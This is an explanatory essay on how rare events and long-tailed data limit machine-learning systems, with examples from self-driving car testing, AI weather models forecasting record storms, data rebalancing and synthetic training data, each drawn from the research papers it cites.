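Ten billion miles is a lot of driving experience. A situation that occurs once in 2 billion miles has a 99% chance of appearing at least once over that distance. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 109 deaths over the same distance. Ten billion miles is also about 1,800 times the 5.6 million miles in the Waymo scaling study.

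How safe a car would be after testing depends on the shape of the tail, which is unknown. With the same starting rate and perfect repair as in Koopman's example, 10 billion miles of testing would leave one surprise per 145 million miles under a Zipf distribution with $a = 2$, but one per 2.1 million miles with $a = 1.1$. These rates differ by a factor of about 70, and we have no traffic measurements that show which value of $a$ is closer to the truth.

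The scaling studies also give no reason to single out 10 billion miles. If path error kept falling as it did in ONE-Drive, going from 1 billion to 10 billion miles would remove about 35% of it, and going from 10 billion to 100 billion would remove about 35% of the rest. Such a curve does not show how many miles would make a car safe enough to drive alone.

Miles driven also differ from miles used for training. A customer's car records mostly ordinary driving, which adds little once a model has mastered it. When a person supervising the car takes over before a mistake, the recording shows what the person did, but not whether the car would have recovered by itself. A billion supervised miles can therefore provide many useful corrections and still leave the car's unsupervised failure rate uncertain.

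Waymo put driverless cars into service with far fewer miles of driving data than Tesla, but the companies' systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much the amount of data matters. Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, use detailed maps, and operate in areas the company has prepared. They also have additional layers of software that check a planned path before the car follows it. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and wants its cars to drive almost anywhere.

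Each of these choices can reduce failures without more training data. Lidar can detect an obstacle that the system has not been trained to recognize, and a restricted operating area removes many rare situations. Waymo's earlier start therefore shows that a company does not need 10 billion miles to run a driverless service within limits. It does not show how either Tesla's or Waymo's system would perform with a different number of miles.

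## What happens when an input is more extreme than any in the training data?

Most surprises for self-driving cars are new kinds of situation. Weather forecasters often face a familiar kind of event at a size nobody has recorded, such as a storm that brings twice the record rainfall. Many examples of smaller storms help only if a model can extrapolate from them.

Collecting more measurements makes new extremes rarer, but not necessarily smaller. If measurements are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next one exceeds all $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, however heavy the tail. How far it exceeds them depends on the tail. After 1,000 measurements, about one new maximum in 500 is more than double the old one if the tail is exponential. If the chance of exceeding a level $x$ falls as $x^{-2}$, one new maximum in four is more than double the old one, and this share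 stays the same however many measurements are collected.

### How extreme values help and harm a fitted model

In *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-Wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) calculate how extreme values affect linear regression, which estimates the weights of $D$ features from $N$ examples with noisy answers. The feature values are independent, and the probability that one exceeds a level $x$ falls as $x^{-b}$, where $b$ is between 0 and 2 and a smaller $b$ means a heavier tail.

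A very large input value is useful in training. Suppose a feature is usually about 1, its weight is 0.3, and the noise in the answer is also about 1. An ordinary example provides little information about the weight. If the feature is 1,000 in one example, it contributes 300 to the answer, and that example determines the weight to within about 0.001.

When the model is in use, the next extreme value may occur in a different feature, whose weight was learned less accurately. If that weight is wrong by 0.05 and the feature's value is 1,000, the model's output is wrong by 50.

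The prediction error is the sum of each weight's error times the value of its feature, so it has the same type of tail as the features. Let $\kappa = N/D$ be the number of examples per feature. Takanami and colleagues find that, for large $\kappa$, the typical error $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\kappa^{-1/b}$. The chance that the error exceeds a fixed size $t$ is proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^b$. The two exponents cancel, so this chance falls only as $\kappa^{-1}$, whatever the value of $b$.

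With Gaussian features (which follow a bell curve), the typical error shrinks as $\kappa^{-1/2}$ and the chance of a large error falls exponentially. The table shows how ten times as much data affects a system whose chance of a large error starts at 1%.

| Distribution of the features | Typical error shrinks by a factor of | New chance of a large error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.2 | about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ |
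| Heavy tail, $b = 1.5$ | 4.6 | 0.1% |
| Heavy tail, $b = 1$ | 10 | 0.1% |

More data therefore improves typical performance faster when the tail is heavy, but large errors remain far more common than in the Gaussian case. Takanami and colleagues show that when the weights and the noise are Gaussian, even the best possible estimator improves at the same rate, so a better training method would not change it.

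They derived these results with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but their simulations agree closely. The model also makes extrapolation easy because the same weights apply to inputs of every size, whereas in the atmosphere the processes that matter can change as a storm grows.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six or twelve hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Physics-based forecasting models use equations for air, heat and moisture, which apply whether or not a similar storm has occurred before.

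In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of every storm in ERA5, deleted the strongest from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet, and tested the model on real storms of that strength. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. From the data for 1979–2015, they deleted every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the snapshots and roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, or about Category 5 as ERA5 represents them. For each training set, the researchers trained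 five networks and started their forecasts from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Everything except a random 25% of snapshots, all without strong cyclones | About the same |
| Everything except the snapshots with strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely below 980 hPa |
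| Everything except strong cyclones in one ocean basin | Weaker than with all the data, but many storms in that basin well below 970 hPa |

The model trained without strong tropical cyclones was often wrong about whether a storm would strengthen or weaken. When a storm was stronger than any in the training data at the start of a forecast, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all the model's forecasts kept the storm's central pressure above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on them would have warned of a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

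The problem did not show up in the usual scores, because this model was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The random deletion shows that the failure did not come from having less data overall. The training data also still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so low pressure itself was not new to the model, but those examples did not teach it about tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two types.

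Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When trained without any from the western Pacific, the model still forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and it did about as well as the fully trained model on three of them. Its weaker results on the others may reflect a shortage of examples, since about half the snapshots with strong cyclones came from the western Pacific.

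The jump in the experiment was large, from 988 hPa in training to below 970 hPa in the test. A storm only slightly stronger than those in training might be easier to forecast, and the forecasts did go several hPa past the training limit. FourCastNet is also an early model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because training it takes little compute. They expect the same failure in newer models that learn in the same way, but they did not test any.

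### Record rainfall in Dubai

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 tested newer models on a real case of record rainfall. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI forecasts of the storm. In ERA5, the 100-kilometre square around the city averaged 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm.

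Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast peaks of more than 50 mm, while the third model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm. GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also predicted the storm quite accurately, so this case does not show that AI models are better at forecasting such records.

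Storms of the same type had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere during the training period. GraphCast could have learned from those storms, which Sun and colleagues call translocation, or extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. To find out which, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm per 12 hours but left the data for Dubai unchanged. The rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm. The forecast winds and pressures were still right, and global accuracy hardly changed.

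What GraphCast learns about rain in other regions therefore affects its forecast for Dubai. The test is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because the altered data still included very strong storms of this type but showed them bringing no more than 30 mm of rain, which would also suppress extrapolation. Deleting the strong storms, as in the cyclone experiment, is a fairer test, but it requires training GraphCast from scratch, which takes a great deal of compute.

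Translocation makes data from other regions useful for predicting locally rare events. Sun and colleagues estimate that Dubai gets a day this wet about once in 150 years. A 42-year record from one place has only a 24% chance of including such a day, and doubling its length raises the chance to 43%. If 100 regions independently had such storms at the same rate, we would expect about 28 of them in the same 42 years. Data from elsewhere cannot help in this way with a storm stronger than any of its type recorded anywhere.

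#### Heavy rain that the models had seen before

GraphCast also did badly on some storms within the range of its training data. Sun and colleagues picked the five wettest storms of the Dubai type from 2020–2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data included a storm of this type with 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

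Part of the reason is that models blur their forecasts. If a model forecasts heavy rain slightly to the east of where it falls, the usual training measure penalises it twice, once for the rain it wrongly forecast and once for the rain it missed. The model risks a smaller penalty by forecasting lighter rain over a wider area. For Dubai, FuXi forecast 44 mm one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead. The event and the training data were the same for both forecasts, so the event's rarity cannot explain the difference, and more examples alone would not fix it.

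A physics-based model can add detail missing from an AI forecast. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which researchers fed forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather into a regional physics-based model. The combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the regional model used a physics-based global forecast.

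### Record heat, cold and wind

Studies comparing AI and physics-based models on other records have produced conflicting results. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts two of them. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that AI models were slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that physics-based models are better at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

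Both findings can be right. About 18 days a year fall in the hottest 5%, so decades of training data contain hundreds of such days for each place, but none as hot as a new local record.

Whether a forecast warns of a record also depends on its form. Training a model that gives a single value to minimise squared error pushes its forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 42 °C, and there is a 30% chance of 45 °C and a 70% chance of 39 °C. The best single forecast by this measure is 40.8 °C, which is below the record. A probabilistic model, which produces many possible forecasts, can show the 30% chance of a new record.

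*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Over land worldwide, the AI models missed far fewer heat records, and their probabilities in the tail were well calibrated. AI models trained further on ECMWF's operational data also did much better than the ensemble when tested against weather station observations. This is strong evidence against the view that AI models in general underestimate records, but it covers only heat.

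A model can also give useful information even if it is consistently wrong about the size of an extreme. If it forecasts 38 °C every time the temperature is about to reach 41 °C, a forecaster can add three degrees. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore scores how informative single-value forecasts could be after statistical correction. In most settings, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than ECMWF's physics-based model for extremes of pressure, temperature, wind and rain. The ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. In practice, though, a forecaster has to know the correction before the record occurs.

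### Good cyclone tracks and weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones of Categories 1 to 5. Each model produced about 50 forecasts per storm, starting 12 hours before the first recorded wind measurement. The study measured how much probability the forecasts gave to the storm's actual position and compared the results with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

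| Storms | AI model | Share of storms it located better than the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 106 from 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| | GenCast | 68% |
| 41 from 2025 | GenCast, with further training on ECMWF's operational data | 78% |
| | FGN, with the same further training | about 90% |

The table leaves out 31 storms because too few forecasts contained a matching cyclone. These exclusions probably do not explain FGN's advantage, since in 2025 an average of 79% of its forecasts contained the storm, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble.

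In 2025, FGN and GenCast underestimated the storms' peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble was within 10% on average. But both AI models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's operational data.

These results are consistent with the experiment with deleted cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong cyclones from training, and a cyclone's path depends mostly on common large-scale winds. Even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones predicted the paths well.

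The weak winds may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the AI forecasts remained close to ERA5's intensities even after further training on data with stronger winds. A model trained on more storms with the same bias would still underestimate peak winds.

WeatherNext Cyclones, a newer model trained on both atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database, supports this explanation. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised high-resolution model. WeatherNext Cyclones uses much coarser input than HAFS, so a lack of fine detail in the input cannot be the main reason that earlier AI models forecast winds that were too weak.

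### Generating storms beyond the record

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging test result in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a storm's rainfall and a description of the desired storm, and generates the remaining hours. They developed it with ten years of hourly rainfall data from southeast Texas, and for this test they withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

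StormGen generated 32 versions of each withheld storm, using the storm's first hours and a general request for an extreme storm. For a typical storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms.

For Harvey, StormGen received one hour of rainfall data from around the time of landfall and generated 64 continuations. Their median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. The reference value was within the range of the continuations, one in ten of which exceeded about 460 mm.

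StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet in one important way, because its input specified that the storm would be extreme, whereas FourCastNet had to infer this from the state of the atmosphere. Tsao and colleagues also withheld extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, so the training data may still have contained very long storms and very intense ones separately. Combining the two is easier than producing an intensity absent from the training data. StormGen also generates all the hours of a storm together, whereas FourCastNet's errors in one step become part of its next input.

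StormGen's results are encouraging for engineers who want to test flood defences, because they need plausible storms rather than a forecast of a particular one. In a separate comparison, 6,000 generated storms included close matches for 45% of the most severe 2% of reference storms. The same number of real storms moved from elsewhere in the region matched only 3%. But Tsao and colleagues warn that generated storms tend to be too long and too wet, so engineers cannot yet use them to estimate how often such floods occur. The paper's test of whether extra storms fill gaps in a flood catalogue used altered historical rainfall instead of StormGen's output, so it does not show how well the generated storms would do.

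Another method starts from a real storm and searches for a small change that would have made it worse. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, changed the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model sent it west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm's minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms for emergency planning and as training data. But if the weather model was trained on past weather, the strength of the new storm depends on the same extrapolation that failed in the cyclone experiment.

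The cyclone paper favors training on storms from physics-based models. Giving rare examples more weight in training doesn't help when there are none, and generative AI models have not yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data. A physics-based model can produce strong storms without needing examples of them, but ordinary simulation would take a very long time to produce the rarest ones.

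Rare-event sampling simulates extremes faster by repeatedly dropping the runs that are not heading towards one and copying those that are. Suppose a storm has to pass four stages of intensification, each with a 10% chance. Ordinary simulation produces about one such storm in 10,000 runs, so 100 storms take about a million runs. Rare-event sampling starts with 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that pass the first stage, and copies them to make 1,000 runs for the next. After four stages, it has produced about 100 storms from 4,000 short runs, though some of the storms share much of their history. A fast AI model can help choose which runs to copy, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI emulator with a climate model for this purpose.

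Any storm added to the training set from a simplified model must also fit into a realistic global weather pattern, or the AI model may learn something physically impossible. Researchers could test whether the method works by repeating the deletion experiment. They would train one model without strong cyclones and another with simulated cyclones in their place, then test both on the real ones.

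## Which data reduce rare failures most, and when does adding data not help?

Simulated storms are one example of targeted data. With random collection, a developer has to gather and check about 100 million recordings to get 100 examples of a kind of input that occurs in one recording in a million.

Suppose a detector, such as an image search for overturned vehicles, picks out one recording in a thousand and catches nearly all recordings of the rare kind. That kind is then about a thousand times more common among the recordings it picks, so a person finds one example per thousand checks instead of one per million. Collecting 100 examples still requires the detector to scan 100 million recordings, but people check only 100,000. At 30 seconds each, checking takes about 830 hours instead of 830,000.

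If the detector catches only half the examples, collecting the same number takes twice as much scanning and checking. The examples it misses may also be the more important ones, because a detector that resembles the car's own vision system will tend to miss the same vehicles the car does.

All this assumes that someone knows the kind of input exists and can recognise examples of it. In the ONE-Drive experiment, the researchers already knew about the two types of scene they targeted. *FairDropout* (2025) points out that most methods for improving accuracy on neglected groups need a group label for every training example, and that labelling a large data set this way takes expertise and is prohibitively expensive.

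### How much can a perfect choice of data achieve?

The counting model gives an upper limit on how much selecting examples can reduce error. For a learner that needs one example per kind, the best set of $n$ examples contains one of each of the $n$ most common kinds. The remaining error is the total probability of the kinds beyond rank $n$, which falls as $n^{-(a-1)}$, compared with $n^{-(a-1)/a}$ for randomly drawn examples.

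| Zipf exponent | Error after a million random examples | Error after a million perfectly chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 2$ | 0.07% | 0.00006% |
| $a = 1.5$ | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| $a = 1.25$ | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| $a = 1.1$ | 32% | 24% |

Choosing examples perfectly divides the error by more than a thousand when $a = 2$, but removes only about a quarter of it when $a = 1.1$. With the heavier tail ($a = 1.1$), a million random examples include about 350,000 different kinds, so far fewer of them are repeats, and the remaining kinds are far too numerous to cover one at a time.

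The case for choosing which data to add, rather than sampling at random, is stronger if some errors do much more harm than others, because developers can start with the most dangerous kinds.

### Resampling, reweighting and mining failures

Developers who can't get new rare examples can make more use of the ones they have. Resampling repeats rare examples in the training data or drops common ones. Reweighting keeps the same examples but counts errors on the rare ones more heavily.

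Neither would help Hutter's table-keeping learner, because a second copy of an example adds nothing to the table. A network that learns only a little from each example can benefit more. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's noise argument, showing a rare example ten times as often makes its signal ten times as strong and leaves the noise from common inputs almost unchanged. The network then needs about a hundredth as many training steps to learn the example, provided the label is right.

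Experiments have been less encouraging. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) reports a test of resampling on a robot model that had many demonstrations of some tasks and few of others. The probability of picking a task with $n_j$ demonstrations during training was proportional to $n_j^q$, so $q = 1$ kept the original frequencies and $q = 0$ made all tasks equally common. Without resampling, the robot succeeded in 26.5% of attempts. Only one of the resampling settings tested improved on this, and only marginally. Repeating the same few demonstrations more often was apparently not enough to teach the rare tasks.

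Rebalancing may also fail to stop further training from harming accuracy on rare classes. According to *LIFT+* (2025), retraining all the parameters of CLIP, a model that links images and text, improved accuracy on common classes but severely reduced it on rare ones, even with a loss function that compensated for class size. The network's representation of a rare class no longer matched new images of that class. Retraining only the final classifier gave higher overall accuracy.

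Dropping common examples can help the group on which a system does worst. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a theoretical analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues of classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap. The most extreme examples determine where such a classifier's boundary falls, and a large group contains more extremes than a small one. Cutting the groups to equal size can therefore reduce the error on the worst group, but it discards information about the larger one.

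Failure mining means running the system, collecting the inputs it fails on, and training on them. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) uses a version of this for models that learn from their own correct solutions. If a model solves a problem in $k$ of $K$ attempts, it gets $K-k$ more attempts, so a problem solved once in eight attempts gets seven more. This makes easy problems less dominant in the training data, but a problem the model can never solve gives it no correct solution to learn from. According to the paper, too many copies of the same material can also reduce variety and cause overfitting.

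Training only on failures can also make a system worse at ordinary inputs. Xia and colleagues avoided this by mixing hard examples with random ones.

### A formula for the size of each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how the error on one group depends on the composition of the training data. Their groups are broad categories, such as older and younger patients, and each contains many kinds of input. The error on group $g$ is approximately

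$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ determine how much each count matters, $p$ and $q$ determine how quickly the error falls as the counts grow, and $\delta_g$ is the error that no amount of data removes.

Suppose two groups follow the same linear rule except for a constant offset. A learner can estimate the shared rule from both groups' data, but it can estimate each group's offset only from that group's data. Adding data from one group therefore improves predictions for the other only up to a point, after which the other group needs more data of its own.

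Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the population. If $p$ and $q$ are the same for all groups, the average error over the population is lowest when the group's share of the training data is proportional to

$$(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

This favours small groups. Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, with equal $\sigma_g$ and $p = 0.5$. The smaller group should supply about 19% of the training data. Compared with a proportional sample, the part of the error that depends on a group's own data falls by 27% for the smaller group and rises by 5% for the larger one. The population average of that part falls by only about 3%, so it reflects little of the smaller group's gain.

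#### How well the formula works

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets, with different results:

- In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, the error depended almost entirely on the group's own data, with exponents of about 0.5. Doubling a group's examples would remove roughly 30% of its reducible error.
- For skin photographs, data from younger patients did little for patients aged 55 or over, but data from the older group did help the younger one.
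- For ratings of history and fantasy books, total data mattered more. Doubling the total would reduce its term by about 23%, while doubling one genre's reviews would reduce that genre's own term by 5% or less.

The fitted values were uncertain, and $p$ and $q$ often differed between groups, which breaks an assumption behind the rule for the best shares.

The researchers also tried to plan data collection from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre. They fitted the formula to the pilot, chose the shares that would minimise the larger of the two genres' forecast errors, and drew a new training set. On average, this gave a lower worst-genre error than equal or proportional shares, without raising the overall error. But the recommended shares depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for the same genre ranged from 0.002% to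 82% across ten pilots, so a developer with only one pilot could easily have been badly misled.

The same study compared improving groups' shares of the training data with reweighting the examples. Reweighting helped most when a group was severely underrepresented, and much less when the shares were already good. It had little effect on two data sets and increased the error on the book ratings. Reweighting can increase error partly because it gives a few examples great influence. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 1% of the training data, each of its examples gets ten times the normal weight, which also magnifies the effect of chance in which examples were included.

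The formula also showed limits in later tests. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), some groups in a medical data set did not improve with more of their own data, so researchers could not fit the power law reliably. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) compares a method adapted from Rolf and colleagues with a direct calculation of which groups to enlarge. On one synthetic benchmark, the direct calculation gave better average and worst-group accuracy, without the five training runs that the adapted method needed for each recommendation. The best group sizes were not necessarily equal.

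### Some rare examples help more than others

Examples from the tail are not always good training material. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing such examples for question answering. They trained a retriever, the component that finds relevant passages for a language model, on generated questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects.

The retriever turns each text into a vector and looks for passages with similar vectors. From about 86,000 generated questions and answers, the researchers selected about 22,000 that another network could reconstruct from their vectors. They expected the retriever to learn these more easily. The table gives results for PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. A search counts as successful if one of the top ten passages contains the answer.

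| Additional training data | Successful searches, rare subjects | Successful searches, common subjects | Correct answers, rare subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 80.0% | 23.7% |
| Random examples of all subjects | not reported | not reported | 23.3% |
| Random examples of rare subjects | 66.8% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Selected examples of rare subjects | 74.5% | 81.3% | 29.8% |
| All 86,000 examples of rare subjects | 72.1% | 73.4% | not reported |

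The three smaller training sets were equal in size. Random examples of rare subjects raised the share of successful searches by 14.5 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 1.5 points. On a second set of questions, they raised the share of correct answers from 21.8% to 27.4%. These results contradict the claim in an appendix to the paper that such examples did not improve performance. Random examples of all subjects made little difference on either set of questions.

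Selection improved results further, and using all 86,000 examples was worse than using the selected 22,000. The full set also made the retriever noticeably worse on common subjects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy, low-quality questions in the full set disrupted what the retriever had already learned.

Choosing examples that are easy to learn leaves out some of the hardest cases. Names with unusual characters or complicated forms accounted for 72% of the failed searches that the researchers examined. The selection had excluded such names because the other network could not reconstruct them, so more examples of the selected type would probably not help. Sending suitable questions to an ordinary word-matching search instead raised the success rate on rare subjects from 74.5% to 79.1%.

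### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce rare events that nobody has recorded, but random simulation is almost as slow as waiting for them. Estimating a probability $p$ to within a relative error $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(p\varepsilon^2)$ random runs (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*). If the probability of a crash is one in a million, estimating it to within 10% takes about 100 million runs.

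They used importance sampling to reduce this number. They made dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then gave each crash less weight according to how much more likely they had made its conditions. To find dangerous conditions, the program ran a batch of simulations, shifted the settings towards the most dangerous few per cent, and repeated.

In a simulation of six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of Californian highway, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation. The simulator varied the vehicles' positions, directions, speeds and driving styles within ranges for ordinary traffic, so it could produce dangerous combinations of normal behaviour but not other hazards, such as a mattress on the road.

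#### Waymo and Mobileye's tools

Car companies now describe much more ambitious systems, but the descriptions are also advertisements. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company uses closed-loop simulation to discover and test rare events before its cars encounter them on the road. An automated critic checks for bad driving in millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo does not report how many rare failures this has removed, or how often a failure in simulation corresponds to one on the road.

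*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor, a Mobileye tool that finds failures and collects training data to repair them. Meteor examines an error and proposes a general description of it, such as "the driving system overlooks pedestrians whose legs are hidden." It then searches millions of hours of driving for similar scenes. If the driving system does much worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the description and passes the scenes on for training. If there are too few recordings, a generative model produces videos of the scene in different conditions.

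Mobileye calls the training method scenario boosting. Ordinary boosting, an older technique, gives more weight to each example a model gets wrong, so it can end up concentrating on mislabelled examples. Scenario boosting instead looks for the worst scenario $s$, judged by the average loss over many variations:

$$\max_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\text{loss}(x,y)\big].$$

Here $G(s)$ produces variations of the scenario, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct answer. A single wrong label barely changes the average, but a failure that recurs in most variations raises it.

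This is a sensible approach to the requirement that someone recognise the kind of situation, since a program does much of the recognising. But the article gives no measured results. It describes the long tail as huge but "enumerable" with the right tools, which is an assumption about the distribution of traffic situations. A tool that repairs one scenario after another would make rapid progress with Koopman's list of 100 surprises and much slower progress with his list of 100,000. Meteor also starts from failures in the training set, so it could miss a kind of situation that no recording contains.

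### When generated data lack the tail

A generative model's output may leave out the rare kinds of data that developers need. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when other models train on such output.

The tail can disappear in several ways. The generator's training data may not have included the rarest kinds. Developers also often restrict a language model to its more likely next words, which makes the text more coherent but removes unusual continuations. In the simplest version of the analysis, the generator produces only the $k$ most common kinds, in their usual proportions and always with correct labels.

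For Hutter's learner, the error after $n$ generated examples is then roughly proportional to

$$n^{-(a-1)/a} + k^{-(a-1)}.$$

More data shrinks only the first term. With $a = 2$ and a cut-off at rank 1,000, the missing kinds have a total probability of about 0.06%. After 100 million real examples, the learner's error would be about 0.007%. After 100 million generated examples, it would be about 0.06%, and another billion would not reduce it.

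A generator trained on about 1.6 million examples would have a cut-off near this rank, under the rough rule that it can produce only the kinds of example expected to appear at least once in its training data. Hutter's learner can never learn more from the generator's output than it would have from the original examples. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, the losses add up over the generations.

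The generator may also keep all the kinds but make the rare ones rarer. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that favours likely outputs, raises an exponent of 2 to about 2.2. The error still falls towards zero, but more slowly, as $n^{-0.45}$ instead of $n^{-0.5}$.

#### Which real data to add

Real examples can fill the gap if they cover the right part of the tail. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that adding examples from just beyond the cut-off restores the normal learning curve, while adding only examples from much further out leaves a floor on the error. They call the more distant examples "worthless", which is too strong, because these examples can lower the error even though they don't restore the rate at which it falls. With a cut-off at rank 1,000 and $a = 2$, real data on all kinds beyond rank 2,000 would lower the floor from 0.06% to about 0.03%. The kinds between the two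 ranks, which are the most common of those the generator omits, would still be missing.

Developers who don't know the cut-off can mix in random real data. If a fraction $\pi$ of the examples are real, the error stays near the floor until the total reaches about $k^a/\pi$. In the same example with 2% real data, that total is about 50 million examples, one million of them real. After that, the error falls again at the rate set by the real examples alone. Generated data are therefore most useful when real data are scarce and the learner has not yet mastered the common kinds.

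Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, by retraining it on text that earlier versions had generated. More text helped less with each generation of the model, and mixing in 2% of the original text considerably reduced the problem. They measured average performance on text, so the test does not show whether the model regained particular rare facts.

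#### Mixing the data or using them in order

The result is less favourable if the generated labels are systematically wrong. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) analyse a model trained on real labels and labels from a biased source. If the biased source supplies a fixed fraction $f$ of the labels, the error approaches a floor proportional to $f^2$ as the amount of data grows. The floor is 25 times as high when half the labels come from this source as when a tenth do.

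Li and Zou show that training on all the synthetic data first and then only on real data can remove this floor, because the real labels gradually correct the bias. The synthetic data help if they give the model a better starting point, especially in respects that the available real data would take a long time to correct. When the two are mixed, the biased labels keep moving the model towards the wrong answer until training ends. A larger model can make this worse because it learns the biased source's errors more completely.

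The analysis covers linear regression with the same inputs in both sources. It does not show whether training on real data last would restore a missing tail. The real data would still have to contain the missing kinds of input.

### When more data do not help

#### The model is too small

A model may see a rare kind many times and still lack room to store it. Dohmatob and colleagues represent this limit with a separate term in their formula that depends only on the size of the model's memory, $d$. With $a = 2$, doubling $d$ removes about 16% of this part of the error if the model stores each kind with a strength proportional to its frequency, as plain SGD roughly does. It removes half if the model stores all the kinds it has seen with equal strength, which is closer to how an adaptive optimizer works.

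Adding examples changes neither figure, and it made one of the small language models in Algayres and colleagues' study worse on the rarest words. A larger model or a different optimizer would address the shortage directly, and with retrieval, the model would not have to store every fact.

#### New sources bring misleading correlations

Data from a new source can teach a model to recognise the source. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that adding medical images from another hospital often made a disease classifier worse, even when the new images made the training data more similar to the test data.

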